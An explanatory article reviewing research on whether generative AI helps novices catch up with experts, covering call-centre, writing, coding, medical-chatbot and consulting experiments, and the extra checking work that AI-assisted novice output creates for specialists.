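# Generative AI and expertise: how far novices catch up, and what it costs specialists

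## The claim and the terms it rests on

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code, images or other material in response to requests in ordinary language. It became widely known after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By January 2026 about half of American workers reported using AI, according to *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026), an MIT study of more than twenty companies. With generative AI, a person can produce a legal memo, a working program or a business plan without the years of training this work used to require. Economists and employers disagree about how this affects people who skipped the training and people who went through it.

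People often treat three separate claims in this debate as one. The first is that AI improves novices' performance more than experts'. The second is that novices with AI still do not reach expert level. The third is that this shortfall creates extra work for experts, who have to check and repair what novices produce.

Each claim can be true without the others. AI might help novices more than experts and bring them up to expert level, as could happen with a standard confidentiality agreement, where a good version differs little from an excellent one. Experts might gain more from AI than novices do, in which case novices would certainly stop short. Checking can take more work even if AI does nothing for quality. For example, a beginner who used to hand in one draft a week and now hands in five of the same quality has given a supervisor five times the reading. And novices may stop short without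 making extra work for anyone, when a middling answer is good enough for the purpose. So economists' finding that the newest workers in a call centre gained most from an AI assistant is very little evidence about who has to check the work.

### Two lawyers and one contract

Suppose a furniture maker wants a contract with its timber supplier, and a law firm asks two of its lawyers to draft it separately. The junior lawyer qualified last year and has never written a supply contract. The senior lawyer has written them for fifteen years.

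The junior lawyer is a novice, meaning a person with little training or experience in the task at hand, whatever their general ability, degree or job title. The senior lawyer is an expert, or specialist (the two words mean the same here), meaning a person whose long training or practice lets them do the task well and recognise when somebody has done it badly. People tend to forget the ability to recognise bad work, although all checking depends on it.

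With an AI model, the junior lawyer has a draft in twenty minutes. It reads smoothly and contains the usual clauses in the usual order. It also lets the mill end the contract on thirty days' notice, although the furniture maker would need about four months to find the same wood elsewhere. Many clients would sign this contract, but the senior lawyer would not have let it leave the office. The draft shows sub-expert competence, meaning work that passes as competent but is below what an expert would produce.

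The senior spots the notice period through tacit knowledge, the know-how that people use but have never written down as rules. The labour economist David Autor (2024), in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, takes the idea from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "We can know more than we can tell". Autor distinguishes procedural expertise, which means following well-practised steps, from expert judgment, which means adapting those steps to a particular case. The junior can learn the steps from a book of model contracts, but the senior senses that thirty days is too short for this client because they have watched earlier deals go wrong. Once somebody notices such a point, the firm can easily write it down and add it to a checklist, but nobody can list them all in advance.

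Suppose a panel marks the drafts out of ten. Without AI, the junior scores 4 and the senior 8. With AI, they score 7 and 9, so the gap falls from four points to two. Levelling is this narrowing of the performance gap between weaker and stronger workers when both use AI. It matters that both use it, because comparing the junior with AI to the senior without it would instead test whether a novice with the tool could stand in for an expert who lacks it.

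Before the contract goes out, the senior spends an hour and a half reading the junior's draft against the facts of the deal. The checking cost is the time and skill needed to find out whether a piece of work is right, as opposed to producing it. AI has cut the junior's drafting time to twenty minutes, but the senior's check still takes an hour and a half. Review burden is the total checking and repair that falls on the people responsible for quality. If the senior supervises eight juniors, the reading takes twelve hours a week when each sends one draft and thirty-six when each sends three. Armstrong and Shah saw a similar shift in the companies they studied, where professional and technical workers increasingly supervise a process they used to carry out themselves. Some of that supervision is tedious reading, and some calls for more skill than the old job did.

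### How researchers measure a gain

Comparing lawyers who use AI with lawyers who do not would mislead, because the keenest or most able may take it up first. In a randomised experiment, researchers assign the tool by chance, so that on average the two groups differ only in having it. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment with 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 in Argentina, run between September and November 2025. Each participant read an email from an imaginary boss, worked through several sources of information and wrote a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. Some had an assistant built on GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, and others worked alone. The researchers recruited people who had at most a high-school diploma or had completed less than half of a further degree, as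 well as people who had completed more than half of one.

The results are in standard deviations (SD), a unit for the spread of scores. If scores follow the usual bell curve, a gain of 0.5 SD moves an average person ahead of about 69 in every 100 people in the comparison group. Without AI, the better-educated participants led by 0.548 SD, which puts their average member ahead of about 71 in every 100 of the less educated. AI raised the scores of the less educated by 1.242 SD and those of the better educated by 0.834 SD. The gap therefore shrank by about 0.41 SD to 0.139 SD, roughly a quarter of its original size. Less-educated people with AI scored about 0.69 SD above better-educated people without it.

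The size of an SD depends on how much scores vary within the group tested. In a 2023 experiment that Cruces and colleagues cite, Noy and Zhang found that ChatGPT improved the writing of 444 college-educated professionals by about 0.45 SD. This doesn't show that the Argentine participants gained two or three times as much, because the tasks differed and the professionals' scores probably varied less, since they were more alike. Studies also define novices differently. Cruces and colleagues sorted people by schooling, on a task meant to need no specialist knowledge, while other researchers sort them by months in the job or by their score on a first attempt. Commentators often treat these different groups as one.

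Firms seldom let economists assign tools at random. But many introduce a tool team by team over several months, so researchers can compare the teams that already have it with the teams still waiting. The call-centre study used this kind of staggered rollout.

Researchers usually estimate the effect in such cases with a difference-in-differences. Say that a firm's London office gets AI and goes from 10 contracts a month to 14, while its Leeds office has no AI and goes from 10 to 11. London improved by 4 and Leeds by 1, so the estimated effect of AI is 3 contracts a month. The method assumes that without AI, London would have improved by as much as Leeds. If London also hired two assistants that month, the estimate is wrong. Researchers can also estimate the effect of AI when people suddenly lose it. Kreitmeir and Raschky used Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT to study software developers' activity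 on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and found that the ban's effect varied with the developers' experience.

Lichtinger points out in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that the best-known experiments, by design, give everyone the same task. In a real law firm, a first-year associate drafts memos while a partner looks after clients and works out legal strategy. An experiment that gives both of them the same contract can correctly show that the associate gains more from AI, but not whether the firm will keep giving contracts to associates at all once AI drafts them well enough.

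### Why a gap can shrink and grow at once

Suppose the junior lawyer finishes 2 contracts a week and the senior finishes 6. With AI, the junior finishes 6 and the senior 12. The junior's output has tripled and the senior's has doubled. The senior used to produce three times as much as the junior and now produces twice as much, so the gap has shrunk as a ratio. But the difference has grown from 4 contracts a week to 6.

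Both statements are correct, and which one to use depends on the question. If each lawyer earns $500 a contract, the senior's weekly lead in pay rises from $2,000 to $3,000. But the number of juniors a firm would need to replace a senior falls from three to two. The claim that "AI narrows the gap" is unclear unless we know whether the gap is a difference or a ratio.

Studies most often report results as percentage gains, which are a ratio measure. Cruces and colleagues cite an experiment with management consultants in which AI improved the work of the initially weaker half by about 43% and that of the stronger half by about 17%. The ratio of the stronger half's score to the weaker half's must have fallen, but the gap in points fell only if the weaker half started above roughly two-fifths of the stronger half's score (17 divided by 43). That seems very likely in a firm that hires selectively,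 but it does not follow from the percentages.

A marking scale with a top score can also produce levelling by itself, because a senior who already scores 9 out of 10 can gain only one more point. Cruces and colleagues checked for this ceiling effect and found that the AI users' scores stayed spread out instead of bunching at the top.

### From computers to generative AI

Economists took notice of levelling partly because it broke a pattern. Since about 1980 computers have mostly raised the pay of educated workers, an effect called skill-biased technological change. Autor attributes this to the ability of conventional computers to follow explicit rules cheaply and without error. They displaced clerks and production workers whose jobs consisted largely of following rules. Doctors, lawyers and engineers kept the decisions that nobody could reduce to rules, and now had cheap information to help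 make them. However, Bigoni, Ichino and colleagues (2025), in *Equalizer or amplifier?*, point to recent evidence that computers widened inequality by education while narrowing it by cognitive ability.

Autor argued in February 2024 that AI could reverse the process. A conventional program needs a programmer to spell out every step, whereas an AI model learns from examples and can pick up some of what experts know but cannot state. With its guidance, he suggested, more workers might do some of the work now reserved for elite professionals, such as drafting legal documents. His precedent, the nurse practitioner, has little to do with AI. Nurse practitioners are American nurses with an additional master's degree who may diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, which once only doctors could do. Their number nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000. This growth required new training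 programmes, a system of certification and a long fight with the doctors' lobby.

Autor claimed that this was attainable but said he was not forecasting it. He also said that the worker needs a foundation to build on, a condition that popular versions of the claim tend to drop. An experienced medical worker might learn to use a new catheter with AI's help, but an untrained adult would be in trouble as soon as the procedure didn't go as expected. On this view, the junior lawyer stands to benefit, but the furniture maker who writes the contract without a lawyer does not, or not safely.

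In March 2025, Project Syndicate's *AI in the Office* predicted that top performers would pull well ahead of everyone else in earnings. That June, *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) offered a reason why AI might help novices catch up in some cases and help top performers pull ahead in others. It distinguishes prediction, which is assigning probabilities to outcomes, from judgment, which is deciding how much each outcome would matter. Estimating how likely the mill is to walk away is prediction, while deciding how badly four months without timber would hurt this client is judgment. AI supplies what weaker workers lack when the difference between workers is mainly in prediction. When the difference is in judgment, stronger workers get more out of AI because they can pick out its good suggestions.

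Their example of the second pattern was a university debating competition, in which generative AI made the stronger debaters 12% more likely to win and changed little for the rest. The article originally also cited a study of scientific discovery, but its editors removed the references after MIT said it had no confidence in the research. The shift in view therefore had somewhat less evidence behind it than it first appeared to, and it did not settle the debate. Leigh (2026), in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, still describes a narrowing of productivity differences that economists have rarely seen, and relies partly on the Argentine experiment.

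The models in those experiments were weaker than the ones people use in December 2026. Current systems work as agents, using a computer to carry out jobs over many steps, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures this ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models are quickly getting better at the skills that AI research needs, and that those skills are becoming harder to measure. The human times need careful interpretation, since METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* likens the people behind its earlier measurements to new hires, who are skilled but lack background on the project.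 Models do less well at work that calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual work from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for employees. OpenAI nonetheless advertises GPT-6.2 Astra, in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, as matching industry standards in professional work.

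"Sub-expert" therefore describes a particular model at a particular time. The 0.139 SD gap between the two Argentine groups comes from one task of about twenty minutes, done with GPT-4.1 in late 2025, and a stronger model might close that gap or widen it again. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff rated models "clearly below the bar" at designing AI tests a year ago, but rate newer ones, such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar".

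## How AI help lifts novices

An AI model can improve a novice's work by supplying know-how the novice lacks or by doing the task itself. Suppose that while the junior lawyer drafts the timber contract, the model suggests asking the client how long it would take to find another supplier. The junior asks, learns that it would take four months, and changes the notice period. The model has passed on a piece of the senior lawyer's know-how. If the junior instead tells the model to write the contract, pastes the result into a letter and sends it, the junior has delegated the task, and the quality of the contract depends on the model.

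A panel might give the two contracts the same mark, and both would narrow the gap to the senior lawyer. But a junior who has picked up some know-how may do better next time without the tool, while one who delegates has had little chance to learn. Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, draw a similar distinction among the experiments that found levelling. They argue that in some the AI supplied expertise that weaker users lacked, while in others it worked on tasks where its output was reliably good.

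### How know-how can travel through a model

The best evidence that AI passes on know-how comes from the call centre mentioned earlier, where staff help customers by text chat. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support workers for a large American business-software company. Most of them worked in the Philippines and answered questions from small American firms about problems such as payroll, taxes and locked accounts. A chat took about 40 minutes, and workers spent most of it diagnosing the problem. Some were much better at this than others. The best workers, for example, asked more questions before offering a solution, so they didn't waste time on the wrong problem.

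The supplier of the AI tool started with GPT-3, an OpenAI model released more than two years before ChatGPT, and trained it further on the company's chat records. Labels showed whether the worker had solved the problem and how long it took, and the supplier gave extra weight to top performers' chats. If chats in which the worker writes "Happy to help you get this fixed asap" tend to end well, the model becomes more likely to suggest that phrase. It can learn good diagnostic questions the same way, without anyone explaining why they are good.

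The model then makes its suggestions when the worker needs them. During a chat, the tool showed possible replies and links to the company's technical documents. The customer saw none of this, and the worker could use, edit or ignore each suggestion. Before the tool arrived, managers had coached each worker once a week on a few selected chats. Often they only pointed to a weak number, such as a long average chat time, without explaining how to improve it.

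An AI suggestion helps only if the worker would not have thought of it. New workers see approaches they have never tried, while the best workers see roughly what they already do. In the April 2023 first draft of their paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues gave this as the reason skilled workers might gain so little.

The same reasoning applies to topics within one person's job. The tool shortened chats about payroll and accounts, which made up half of all chats, by about 10%. It shortened chats on moderately rare topics by 14%, and chats on the rarest topics, for which it had few examples to learn from, by 11%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also ranked topics by how often each worker had encountered them, holding constant how common the topic was overall. The tool shortened chats by 15% on the topics a worker had encountered least and by 10% on those they had encountered most. This seems to measure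 the mechanism fairly directly, because it compares familiar and unfamiliar topics for the same worker.

### Who gained in the call centre

The company introduced the tool mainly between autumn 2020 and the following winter. Each worker first had to attend a three-hour online session, and only two people taught the sessions, so members of the same team got the tool months apart. In October 2020 about 5% of a typical team had it, and by January 2021 about 70% did. This staggered timing allowed the researchers to use a difference-in-differences design.

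Managers did not choose at random which workers got the tool first. Workers who eventually got it were already solving 2.0 problems an hour beforehand, compared with 1.7 for those who never did. When the researchers adjusted only for location and date, the tool appeared to raise output by 24%. When they also compared each worker with their own past output and adjusted for growing experience, the estimate fell to 15%, or about 0.3 more problems solved an hour. Chats became almost four minutes shorter, and workers handled more of them at once. The share of problems solved and customer satisfaction barely changed on average.

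The gains varied widely with skill and experience. The researchers ranked workers on speed, problems solved and customer satisfaction before they had the tool. With it, the weakest fifth solved 36% more problems an hour and the strongest fifth showed no significant change, so the gap between them narrowed both as a ratio and as a difference. The pattern by experience was similar, with large gains for people in their first month and none for those with more than a year in the job.

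New workers also improved faster with the tool. Everybody started at about 1.8 solved problems an hour. Those without the tool needed eight to ten months to reach 2.5, while those who had it from their first day got there in two months and passed 3 after five months. Workers who received it in their fifth month improved faster from then on.

Weak workers might have improved without AI. A worker who ranks last after a few unlucky months will probably do better in the next few, and a lucky top performer will probably do worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for this and found that output rose after the tool arrived among strong, middling and weak workers alike. If only luck were involved, the strong workers' output should have fallen.

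With the tool, novices probably also made less work for their supervisors. Customers had asked to speak to a manager in about 6% of chats, and that share fell by almost a quarter after the tool arrived. The data covered only these requests, not how often a manager stepped in.

### Signs that know-how moved, and what it did to the best

If the tool passed on the habits of top workers, weaker workers should have started to write like them. To test this, the researchers used software that scores how similar two texts are in meaning, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The chats of strong and weak workers scored 0.55 against each other without AI and 0.61 with it. One person's chats from different months scored about 0.67, so the tool closed roughly half of the gap it could have closed. The weaker workers' writing changed more than the stronger workers', which suggests that the weaker workers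 moved towards the stronger ones.

This evidence is weaker than it first appears. Delegation could produce the same convergence, since two workers who paste in the same suggestion will sound alike even if neither has learned anything. Customers may also have raised different problems over time. The tool also made workers' English more fluent, especially in the Philippines, which is useful but different from the tacit knowledge of an experienced troubleshooter.

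The best workers handled a few more chats at once, but they solved a slightly smaller share of problems and their customers were slightly less satisfied. The researchers suspect that the suggestions distracted them, or that they accepted an adequate reply instead of taking the time to write a better one. Skilled writers may have a similar problem. *AI and jobs*, a 2025 review of the evidence, describes research in which extensive use of AI as a ghostwriter lowered the quality of higher-skilled creatives' work because they stuck too closely to its suggestions.

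Top workers nonetheless followed the tool's advice more often as the months passed, as did their weaker colleagues. This could eventually undermine the mechanism, since the supplier trains the tool on top workers' chats. If they mostly repeat its suggestions, it has fewer new solutions to learn from. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign that the tool was getting worse during their study, but the study was too short to show whether it eventually would.

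### What happened when the tool failed

The clearest way to tell whether workers have learned skills or are only relying on the tool is to take it away. The researchers could not do this deliberately, but the system sometimes crashed for minutes or hours. On 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer running a load test brought it down. During an outage, a worker who had only been copying suggestions should have slowed to their old speed or below it.

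During outages of the AI tool, workers finished chats 15% to 25% faster than they had before they started using it. The gain was slight when an outage came a month after a worker got the tool, but larger after three months. Workers who had followed its suggestions closely from the start became faster even during outages, while those who had mostly ignored them did not. The researchers conclude that workers learned by trying the suggestions and seeing how customers reacted.

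The outage estimates are noisy because outages were rare, and the chats that arrived during them may have been easier. Taken literally, the estimates imply that workers sped up more during outages than when the tool was working, when chats were only 10% to 15% shorter. It is hard to believe that losing the tool helped. The researchers also knew only how long these chats lasted, not whether the worker solved the problem. And workers chose how closely to follow the advice, so those who followed it may already have been keener to learn. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of how programmers practise, treats the outage result as an exception in a literature that mostly measures people while they still have the tool.

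The tool was also unusual because its supplier had trained it on the work of the best people in the same job at the same company, whose product changed slowly. A general chatbot is trained on far more text, but not on data showing which of the firm's workers are good at their jobs.

### Professional writing: the person forwards the result

Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, tested one such general chatbot, ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. In January and February 2023 they recruited 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers, consultants and managers, and gave each of them two writing tasks from their own occupation. The tasks were press releases, short reports, analysis plans and delicate emails, and each took 20 to 30 minutes. After the first task, a randomly chosen half signed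 up for ChatGPT and could use it for the second. The others signed up for an unrelated text editor, so that both groups had to go through a sign-up. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the work from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used AI.

Those with ChatGPT took 11 minutes less than the other group's average of 27, and their marks rose by 0.45 SD. People who had done badly on the first task gained one or two marks, while those who had done well kept their marks, and both saved about ten minutes.

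The correlation between a person's first and second marks was 0.41 in the group without ChatGPT, but only 0.14 in the group with it. Earlier performance was therefore a much weaker predictor of later writing quality among people with ChatGPT.

This happened mostly because people delegated the task to ChatGPT. A third of the ChatGPT group said they had submitted its first answer without editing it. Another 53% said they had edited, but after pasting in a large block of text they worked for only 3.3 minutes on average, often just changing a placeholder or moving a sentence. People who spent longer editing did not get better marks. The researchers also had some of ChatGPT's raw answers marked, and the people who used ChatGPT scored no higher than those answers.

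A rough calculation fits this account. About 80% of the group used ChatGPT, and their use was unrelated to their first mark. If the other 20% kept the old relationship between first and second marks, and the users' second marks had nothing to do with their first, the figure for the whole group would be about 0.08 (a fifth of 0.41), not far below the actual 0.14. The weaker writers could close the gap without improving, by handing in text from ChatGPT, which wrote better than they did.

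Noy and Zhang had chosen tasks that suit this approach, since participants could paste the whole assignment into ChatGPT and didn't need precise facts or knowledge of a particular company. Two weeks later, about a third of the participants who weren't using ChatGPT at work said it wasn't useful in their job, mostly because it lacked specific knowledge about their customers or products. Work on the furniture maker's contract is more like those jobs than like writing a press release.

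### Software: large gains, but for whom?

Programmers with GitHub Copilot fall somewhere in between. In 2022 and 2023, Copilot, which was trained on public code, worked like autocomplete, suggesting the next few lines as a programmer typed. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined experiments on 4,867 developers at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Each company randomly chose which developers got Copilot first. The researchers counted pull requests, which are bundles of code changes that developers submit for review before they become part of the product.

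Developers who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests a week. Because 30% to 40% of developers never tried the tool, Cui and colleagues scaled up the effect of offering it to estimate the effect on those who used it. In a simplified example, if a firm offers a tool to 100 people, half of them use it, and the whole group's output rises by 5%, then the users' output must have risen by about 10%, provided the tool does nothing for the other half. During the first months at Microsoft and Accenture, being offered Copilot raised output by less than 5%, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

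The estimate is also imprecise, because developers' output varies greatly from week to week and many weeks contain no pull requests. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 46%. Of the three companies, only Microsoft showed a statistically significant increase in pull requests when analyzed separately.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* reports in its abstract that less experienced developers gained more from AI help. This finding comes from Microsoft, the only company in the study with the necessary data, where output rose by 27% to 39%, depending on the measure, among developers with shorter service and by 8% to 13% among those with longer service. But none of these differences was statistically significant. When the researchers instead sorted developers by how much they had produced before the experiment, pull requests rose 33% for the less productive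 half and 24% for the more productive half, a difference that could easily be chance.

Being new to Microsoft is also a poor proxy for being a novice, because a recent hire may have programmed for a decade elsewhere. The cutoff for newcomers was somewhere between two and four years at the company. Newcomers were more likely than longer-serving employees to try Copilot (82% against 72%) and to keep using it. A company that offers everyone the tool may therefore see newcomers gain more partly because they use it more.

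It isn't clear whether Copilot passed on know-how. Developers accepted only about a quarter of its suggestions, so they were not delegating in the way Noy and Zhang's writers were. Public code contains the habits of many experienced programmers, and juniors might well learn from seeing those habits in Copilot's suggestions. But Cui and colleagues did not observe anyone working after losing access to the tool, or test whether juniors' code came to resemble that of seniors. Newer coding agents make the question harder still, because they can write, run and correct an entire change, which makes delegation far easier than it was with autocomplete.

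### The Argentine experiment, with and without AI

Cruces and colleagues offer the most useful comparison of the two explanations, because they recorded participants' conversations with the AI and then tested everyone without it. AI raised everyone's scores and closed about three-quarters of the gap between the less and the better educated. Better spelling and smoother prose cannot explain all of this, because AI also helped participants identify what had gone wrong in the imaginary business. The share who did so correctly rose from about half to 84% among the less educated, and from 65% to 88% among the better educated.

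Another AI model, GPT-5-mini, marked the answers and might have favored AI writing. To check, two economics students marked a tenth of the answers by hand, without knowing who had used AI. Their marks closely matched the model's, with correlations above 0.9.

The conversations look a lot like delegation. Of the 471 people who used the assistant, about two-thirds asked it to draft the reply, and 64% pasted its text into their answer in full. Most of the others combined its text with their own or paraphrased it. On average, people sent it almost three messages. The researchers had already loaded the business report into the assistant, so people did not have to give it the facts. In an ordinary office, a novice would first have to work out which documents matter.

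The two groups used the assistant about equally, but in somewhat different ways. Better-educated participants gave it more detailed guidance on how to reason through the problem and more often began with a specific request. Less-educated participants were 10 percentage points more likely to paste in an entire answer. Cruces and colleagues think this helps explain why a gap remained. That may be right, but the remaining gap could also be due to chance. If AI had made the two groups equal, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in nine.

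Right after the task, the researchers took the AI assistant away. They asked participants to explain the root cause of the problem, as if their boss had not yet read the email, and to answer two multiple-choice questions about the material. Participants who had used AI did no worse than those who had worked without it, as they might have if they had only been forwarding text. Less-educated participants who had had AI scored 0.171 SD higher than those who had not, about a seventh of the 1.242 SD gain that AI had given them on the task itself. Among the better educated, the gain was 0.071 SD, too small to distinguish from zero. The better educated were again clearly ahead of the less educated, by 0.200 SD.

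The averages combine people who used the assistant very differently. Cruces and colleagues divided the AI group by how much help people requested and how long they spent on the task. Among those who requested a lot of help, quick and slow workers did about equally well on the task, scoring 1.97 SD and 1.88 SD above the average of less-educated people without AI. In the follow-up, the quick workers scored only 0.07 SD and the slow workers 0.73 SD. So the assistant could produce a good answer for someone who paid little attention, but that person could not explain the answer a few minutes later.

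The better-educated participants who took a lot of help and hurried did particularly badly, scoring about 0.10 SD in the follow-up, while better-educated people who had never had the AI averaged 0.30 SD. This gap doesn't show that delegation harmed them, because the researchers randomly assigned only access to the AI, not how long people spent. People who rush may be less interested or less careful, and might have done poorly anyway. The results held up when the researchers allowed for age, gender, education, employment and work experience, but none of these measures how much people care about an online task.

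The follow-up was also a less demanding test than the call-centre outages. It came immediately afterwards and concerned the same problem, an imaginary café that was losing money. A participant could do well by remembering what the assistant had written, without necessarily getting better at diagnosing other businesses. Cruces and colleagues avoid the word "learning" for this reason and speak of gains that "carry over". During the outages, by contrast, support workers had to help new customers, and they had used their tool for months.

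## Where novices with AI stop short of experts

The participants in the Argentine experiment started with a ready-made problem and an assistant that already had the documents. The junior lawyer has to find out which facts matter for the timber contract, give them to the model, decide whether to trust the draft, and get the mill to sign it. A novice can fall short at any of these steps, even if the model is very good at the subject.

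### Telling the model what is wrong

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well ordinary people get medical help from a chatbot. Between August and October 2024 they recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant played a patient in one or two of ten written scenarios, such as a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema with friends. Participants chose what to do, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, and four others had listed the conditions that fitted.

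The researchers randomly gave most participants one of three 2024 chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The rest could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a web search or what they already knew.

When given a whole scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. People without a chatbot chose the right action about as often, but their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which is very roughly 45% of cases compared with a third.

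The models usually had the answer, but the people using them usually didn't end up with it. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with 95% when given the full scenario, largely because people had left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and only seven of those people mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

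People also missed correct answers that the models had suggested. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. People then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

Doctors interview patients because patients often don't know which symptoms matter. Working out which ones do is a large part of what an expert adds, and the chatbots mostly left it to the patient. But medical training does not guarantee good use of a model either. Bean and colleagues cite research in which doctors with AI help diagnosed only marginally better than doctors without it, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

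The participants were not ill, and they were working from a script about mostly common conditions. Someone in real pain might describe it better, or might panic. The models are also more than two years old, and a newer one that asked more questions could recover some of the missing information. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but consider it unclear whether their users would do better. One reason is that when an AI model played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real people did, and its results on each scenario were unrelated to theirs. A developer who tests a medical chatbot this way would therefore probably overestimate how well it works for real users.

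### Tasks inside and outside the frontier

The British participants would have done better to trust the model more. Professionals can trust a model too much, accepting its answer to a question they could have answered correctly themselves.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about 7% of the firm's consultants below management level. The researchers first measured each consultant's skill on a task done without AI. They then randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, the best model available in spring 2023, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to use it well. Taking part counted towards the consultants' annual bonus, so they had a reason to try.

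About half of them, 385 people, had 90 minutes to invent a shoe for a neglected market. They worked through up to 18 assignments, such as proposing ten ideas, dividing the market into segments and writing a press release. Consultants without AI completed 82% of the assignments, and those with it completed more than 90%. In the later journal version, also titled *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, the average mark was 4.38 without AI, 5.68 with GPT-4 and 5.86 with GPT-4 and the training, a gain of roughly a third. In the 2023 working paper, the gain was about 40%.

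The gains that Cruces and colleagues cite, 43% for the weaker half of the consultants and 17% for the stronger half, also come from the working paper. They deserve more caution than they usually get, because they compare the AI users' marks on the shoe task with the same people's marks on the first task, about launching a new drink, and leave out the consultants who worked without AI. Part of the difference between the two figures may therefore be due to luck evening out, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for in the call centre. The overall gain doesn't have this problem, because it compares people with AI to people without it. The abstract of the published version no longer includes the 43% and 17% figures.

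The other 373 consultants had to advise an imaginary company on which of its brands had the most room to grow. They had notes from interviews with company insiders and a spreadsheet of financial results. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews pointed to a different brand from the one the figures alone suggested. When given all of this material, GPT-4 tended to recommend the wrong brand. Of the consultants working without AI, 84% got the right answer, compared with 71% of those using GPT-4 and 60% of those who used GPT-4 and had the training. Together, the two AI groups scored 19 percentage points lower than the group without AI.

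The capability frontier is the boundary between tasks an AI model does well and tasks it does badly. Dell'Acqua and colleagues call it jagged because two tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides. GPT-4, for example, did well at inventing and marketing a shoe but badly at choosing the brand.

### Why the consultants couldn't see the frontier

Both tasks resembled the consultants' everyday work, and the firm uses some versions of them to screen job applicants. This familiarity may have misled the consultants. A colleague who writes an excellent market analysis can probably also read interview notes properly, but an AI model that does the first well may fail at the second. The researchers tried several versions before they found a business case that GPT-4 got wrong but consultants could solve.

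A consultant who reread a wrong answer written with AI would also have found a clear and well-argued case. Graders rated the quality of the recommendations from 1 to 10, and the average was 5.86 for consultants without AI, 6.90 for those with GPT-4 and 7.33 for those who also had the training. The AI users' ratings were higher even among people who had recommended the wrong brand. Consultants with AI also spent less time on the problem, 26 to 31 minutes on average, compared with 38 for those without.

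On the shoe task, the training led people to paste in more of GPT-4's text, and people who pasted more got better marks. If it encouraged the same habit on the brand task, that could explain why trained people did worse there. This is a guess, and the difference between the two AI groups was only borderline significant.

Better instructions from the developer would give only limited help. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* points out that models acquire abilities that nobody deliberately gave them, and that these abilities change with each new version. People therefore learn where the frontier lies mostly by trial and error and by swapping tips online, and what they learn about one model may be wrong for the next. A 2026 model might well solve the brand problem, since models have become better at reading long documents carefully, but that would be little help in predicting which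 other tasks it would get wrong.

These consultants were also far from novices. Most could have solved the brand problem themselves, and their mistake was to let GPT-4 solve it for them. Someone who could not have solved it alone would presumably have been even less likely to notice GPT-4's error, although the experiment did not include such people.

### Consultants doing data science

In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave consultants tasks for which their firm, again Boston Consulting Group, would normally bring in a data scientist. Most of the consultants had never written code. Some got ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, and 20 minutes of training in using it. The others got 20 minutes of training in using public resources such as Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions.

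Each participant then had 90 minutes for each of two tasks, drawn at random from three: coding, statistics and prediction. The firm's data scientists and researchers at OpenAI had designed the tasks to be too hard for ChatGPT to complete on its own, so the user had to step in at several points. Many of Noy and Zhang's writers pasted in the assignment and handed in the result, which would have failed here.

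The benchmark was the average score of data scientists who did the same tasks without AI, which was set to zero. The consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher than those without it on coding, 20 points higher on statistics and 17 points higher on prediction, but as a group they still fell short of the data scientists. ChatGPT users who already had some coding skills did as well as the data scientists on coding and statistics, but a large gap remained on prediction.

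These data scientists worked without AI, as few do in December 2026. If both groups had used AI, the gap might have been larger, or smaller if the data scientists had little left to gain.

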